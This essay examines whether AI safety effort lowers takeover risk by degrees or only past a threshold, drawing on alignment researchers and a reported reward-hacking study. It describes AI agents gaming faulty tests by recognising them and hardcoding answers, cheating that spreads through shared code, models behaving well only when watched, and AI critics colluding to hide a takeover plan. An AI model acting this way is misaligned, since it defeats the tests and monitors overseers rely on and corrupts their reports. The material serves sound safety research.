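Nobody has yet built an AI that could take over the world, so it is hard to check directly whether safety work lowers danger by degrees or all at once. The evidence is indirect and consists of arguments about how such a system would differ from today's, researchers' judgements, and measurements of how current systems misbehave.

The word "solved" also doesn't settle whether safety is binary or graded. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if humanity builds superintelligent agents, becomes able to safely use their main beneficial capabilities, gets the main benefits of superintelligence, and never loses control. Losing control counts as failure, but if humanity keeps control by never building such agents, it has neither failed nor solved the problem.

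By this definition, a world has also solved the problem if it ran a 60 percent risk of losing control and got lucky. Evidence for a threshold in the safety stock S therefore has to come from how AI systems might fail.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will have to align the first AI capable of taking over without having practised on one. If a weaker system misbehaves, people can shut it down, find the cause and try again, but there may be nobody left to try again after a system that can overpower everyone misbehaves. Yudkowsky compares this to raising a dragon in a city. Its keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but their methods have to work the first time on a grown dragon that could burn the city down. He doesn't think gradual progress in AI removes the problem, because this is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow.

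He supposes that 24 things change between the systems people can safely study and the ones that could kill them. Researchers notice early signs of 12 and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. If every surprise is fatal, the chance of survival is zero until researchers anticipate all six, as in the binary model. But if each has an independent 10 percent chance of being fatal, the chance of survival is 53 percent, and anticipating one more raises it to 59 percent.

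Having only one try therefore creates a threshold only if nearly everything has to go right. Yudkowsky also claims this. He doubts that even two thirds of the solutions found on weaker systems would carry over, and he thinks two thirds would not be enough.

Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that a difference between two situations matters only if it affects whether the method works. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agrees that it would be foolish to assume that an AI that behaved well when it had no chance to seize power would still behave well when it had one. His main worry is that an AI might be working against its developers, because they would then see only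 the failures it couldn't hide or had no reason to hide.

Soares describes how training could produce such an AI in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Developers who penalise a system for obviously dangerous actions can penalise only those they notice, so the system may learn to avoid dangerous actions only where somebody would catch and stop it. It would then behave well in every test until it became too strong for anyone to stop. Karnofsky thought other ways of training might avoid this and still produce systems capable enough to help with alignment research.

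If Soares is right, the danger appears suddenly as capability rises, with no warning in the earlier record. But a threshold in capability doesn't determine how the risk depends on safety work. Research that made dangerous systems less common or easier to expose could still lower the risk gradually.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is an example of how one failed part can destroy a whole system, even if the rest is well engineered. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Hot gas escaped through the joint, and the shuttle broke apart. Before the launch, though, the danger had been a matter of degree, because colder rubber seals less well, and several earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings that engineers could inspect. An AI that hid its failures would not leave comparable evidence.

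### Why the evidence so far may come from the easy part

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, considers most current language models fairly well aligned. This reassures him little, he writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), because it is still easy to detect misalignment. People can check what current models do by reading the record of their actions, and the misaligned models researchers have found were easy to catch because their bad intentions appeared in their visible reasoning. He expects both advantages to shrink as AI becomes smarter than its overseers and better at hiding.

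At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger named three ways training might produce misaligned systems and estimated how likely each was to be a catastrophic problem.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | What he thought in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict large amounts of text | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Further training that happens to favour a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in an easy form |
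| Training by reward on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company | 20–25% | Hardly met yet |

The last worried him most because training for success at such tasks rewards gathering money and power. Developers had not yet done much of this training, but he thought they were clearly moving towards it.

Hubinger doesn't combine the three risks into a total. If they were independent, the midpoints of his first estimates would give a total risk of 37 percent, and his lower figure for text prediction, the least worrying of the three, would reduce that only to 34 percent. A researcher can therefore be right that alignment has gone better than expected and still think that most of the risk remains.

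He also uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks little evidence so far rules out the Apollo level. This is a claim about the difficulty, D, which can be large even if there is no sharp threshold between safe and unsafe. Parts of his advice suit each notion. He wants methods that developers could trust to work in one attempt, without being able to check the result. He also wants as much of a buffer as possible around the goals of training, in case some of the training pushes a model the wrong way, and such a buffer is useful even if nobody knows how much is enough.

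### The case for degrees

Karnofsky objected in a 2022 footnote to talk of "solving" "the" alignment problem. He pictured developers taking as many measures as they could to make catastrophe unlikely for a particular system in a particular setting, then using that system to improve the measures for its successors. Developers would face a series of alignment problems for systems of different capability, and some would be very easy because the systems weren't very powerful.

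The objection contains two separate claims. The first is that there is no single point at which safety is solved for all levels of capability. The second is that, at any one level, developers reduce the probability of catastrophe by varying degrees rather than ruling it out. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that each level has a sharp threshold between safe and unsafe.

Several researchers interviewed by Transformer expect to have room for mistakes. Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his safety job, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved very smoothly. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks developers can improve their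 safeguards step by step along with their models.

Danger could jump even if capability improves smoothly. A model slightly better at hacking than its predecessor could be the first to get past a particular defence. Amodei, also quoted in the article, expects problems especially when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they will then be able to do many more things, including hiding their actions. Leike himself says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

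Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives numerical estimates that reflect the view that effort matters by degrees. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* describes five levels of effort. At the highest, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety while AI develops slowly, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent. At the lowest, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75 percent. At the three levels in between, the American government secures one to three years for safety work, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, or a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.

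These figures are judgements rather than results from an experiment or data set. The AI Futures Project also chose 75 percent as its illustrative risk at full speed, but that adds little support. If the figures are roughly right, effort makes a large difference, since going from 75 to 7 percent means cutting the cumulative hazard by a factor of 19.

The estimates don't distinguish between the two notions, though, because uncertainty about a sharp threshold could produce the same numbers. They also don't isolate the effect of safety research, because the most ambitious plan also includes slower development and international cooperation. They conflict only with confidence that existing methods are enough or that no feasible amount of work would be enough.

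*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, offers a practical plan for working by degrees. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will succeed. He argues that developers should instead get good at catching and correcting failures, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. They would train a model and examine it with many methods, such as searching its internal workings for signs of deception and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model after its release.

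Bowman argues that no single check is reliable enough on its own, but that about half a dozen together should catch any dangerous misalignment in a system roughly as capable as human experts. He doesn't extend this claim to much more capable systems, which might get past the checks in ways no human tester had thought of.

### Parts that must all work and safeguards that must all fail

Bowman's plan is promising if catastrophe requires many safeguards to fail together. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that one important failure is enough to cause it. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky suggests that this difference explains much of the disagreement about how hard alignment is. He doesn't think either view is clearly right.

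The table compares two cases. In one column, safety requires six parts to all work, and each works 90 percent of the time. In the other, six safeguards each catch 70 percent of dangerous failures, and one catch is enough to prevent catastrophe.

| | Six necessary parts | Six safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe if failures are independent | 53% | 99.93% |
| The same, after halving one component's failure rate | 56% | 99.96% |
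| The same, if one component never works | 0% | 99.76% |
| The same, if all six always fail together | 90% | 70% |

Mediocre safeguards, any one of which is enough, do far better than good parts that are all necessary. All six safeguards fail together in only 0.07 percent of cases, so the developer could lose one completely with little added risk. When every part is necessary, losing one is fatal however good the rest are.

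Each added independent safeguard thus removes a constant share of the remaining risk, while the dangers from necessary parts add up, as cumulative hazard does. If each necessary part is a research problem that is either solved or unsolved, solving only five of the six provides no safety, as in the binary model.

The dispute is about whether failures are independent. Shared failures remove most of the protection, as in Dung and Mai's example of ten safeguards, and even partial overlap greatly reduces it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that something defeats all six safeguards at once, such as an AI that can always tell when it is being tested. The risk is then at least 5 percent, about 70 times the figure for independent failures, and adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring it below 5 percent.

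Karnofsky describes one way this could happen when AI systems check each other. A system proposes a plan that would end in humans losing power, and developers ask other systems to criticise it. A critic clever enough to see the danger may also see that the AI systems left in charge would reward it for keeping quiet. A critic too weak to notice the reward might also miss the danger. Karnofsky considers the likelihood of such collusion a major open question. He proposes varying the critics' abilities, incentives and access to information to make it harder for them to coordinate. The checks wouldn't need to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less attractive.

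Bowman also warns that each time developers adjust the training and rerun the same checks, they risk selecting a model that evades the checks instead of one that is aligned. He thinks excellent versions of all the checks might remain reliable through thousands of such rounds, while a set of only two or three could fail after a handful. He adds that the number of rounds depends on how likely misalignment was in the first place.

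The table gives the chance that developers end up with a misaligned model, assuming that aligned models always pass and that developers keep making fresh attempts until a model passes.

| Share of attempts that produce a misaligned model | Six independent checks | Six checks that miss the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 23% |
| 99% | 7% | 97% |

If training usually goes well, passing six independent checks is very good evidence that a model is safe. If training almost always goes badly, the same checks still leave a 7 percent risk, because developers reject so many bad models that one can eventually pass. The risk would be higher if later attempts became better at evading the checks.

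### Cheating among AI agents

Nobody can yet measure whether very capable AI systems would fail together, but researchers have measured whether current ones do by studying reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on it with 20,111 AI agents.

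Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were instructed not to give the tests any special treatment, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it.

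Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone. When their file showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when it showed only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats for three models, with 78 agents in each group.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
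| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The rate for gpt-5.6-luna starts much higher here than the 7 percent for agents working alone. A separate experiment suggests that one reason is the statement that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests. When Vaid told lone agents this, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Agents in a team who had an empty file and were not told this cheated in only 4 of 68 cases.

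The results show that assuming independence can lead to large errors. If six agents each cheated 7 percent of the time independently, all six would cheat about once in 8.5 million cases. If instead one cheats 7 percent of the time and the other five each copy it 94 percent of the time, all six cheat about once in 20 cases. A developer who relied on several copies of a model to stop each other from cheating, but had tested them only one at a time, would have greatly overestimated the protection.

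Catching cheats didn't stop them from spreading either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. They may have learned how from the rejected code.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better, particularly if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that the system hadn't labelled, but 82 percent copied one that it had accepted. In another experiment, with one unlabelled cheat visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Each warning removed about 80 percent of the remaining cheating, similar to the curve on which safety work removes a constant share of the risk. Seeing accepted cheats had a less even effect. For gpt-4.1, the first accepted cheat raised cheating by 77 percentage points, and two more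 added only 8. Small changes in these agents' surroundings could therefore have gradual or abrupt effects, depending on what changed.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar among agents working on mathematical proofs. One of them found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true and the automatic checker accepted the proof. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. According to Vaid, agents who reported the cheating had no tools to stop it.

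Cheating does not always spread in this way. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in Vaid's experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the set-up, since another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a model from OpenAI. The spread also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, while none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The habit was also weaker without the earlier conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

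All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. None of the agents was trying to gain power or escape control. The study matters to the dispute about safeguards because it gives a concrete case in which failures depended on each other so strongly that the group's failures could not be predicted from rates measured on single agents.

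### From measured rates to more capable systems

A high rate of misbehaviour is easier to interpret than a low or zero rate, which has more possible explanations. If 94 percent of agents break an explicit rule, the training that should have prevented it has failed in that setting, and researchers can compare fixes by how much they reduce the rate.

Part of the problem is the small number of tests. Even if the 84 clean results for Claude Opus 5.5 were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI quoted by Transformer, thinks companies need to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

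More tests help only if the situations that matter resemble the tests. Karnofsky imagines a developer who trains away bad behaviour in the worst 1 percent of cases, then in the worst 1 percent of those, and so on for five rounds. In a sense, the developer has dealt with all but one case in ten billion. Karnofsky doesn't conclude that the risk in real use would be that low, because the system will meet situations and opportunities that were absent from its training, such as a real chance to take over.

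A clean test record is stronger evidence against hidden misalignment if a misaligned system would fail the tests more often. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being secretly misaligned, and it passes 300 independent tests.

| How often a misaligned model gives itself away | Chance that it is misaligned after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 tests | 5% |
| Once in 10,000 tests | 49% |
| Never | 50% |

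In the first row, tests on current systems are strong evidence, and developers can reduce the risk by testing more and fixing what they find. In the last row, developers learn nothing before the critical try. Researchers who expect to learn from failures and those who expect a sudden failure disagree largely about which row will describe more capable systems. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising tests, which would move them down the table. He hopes that examining models' internals will slow that move, because a more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test but may not find it any easier to avoid thinking about pretending.

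Researchers can estimate the missing number for models they have deliberately made misaligned, because they already know those models are misaligned. Bowman wants teams with full knowledge of a developer's checks to build such models and try to get them past all of the checks at once, which would also show whether the checks fail together. A team that succeeds has found a flaw in the checks. Bowman regards a team's failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because training could produce many kinds of misaligned model that the team had not thought to build.
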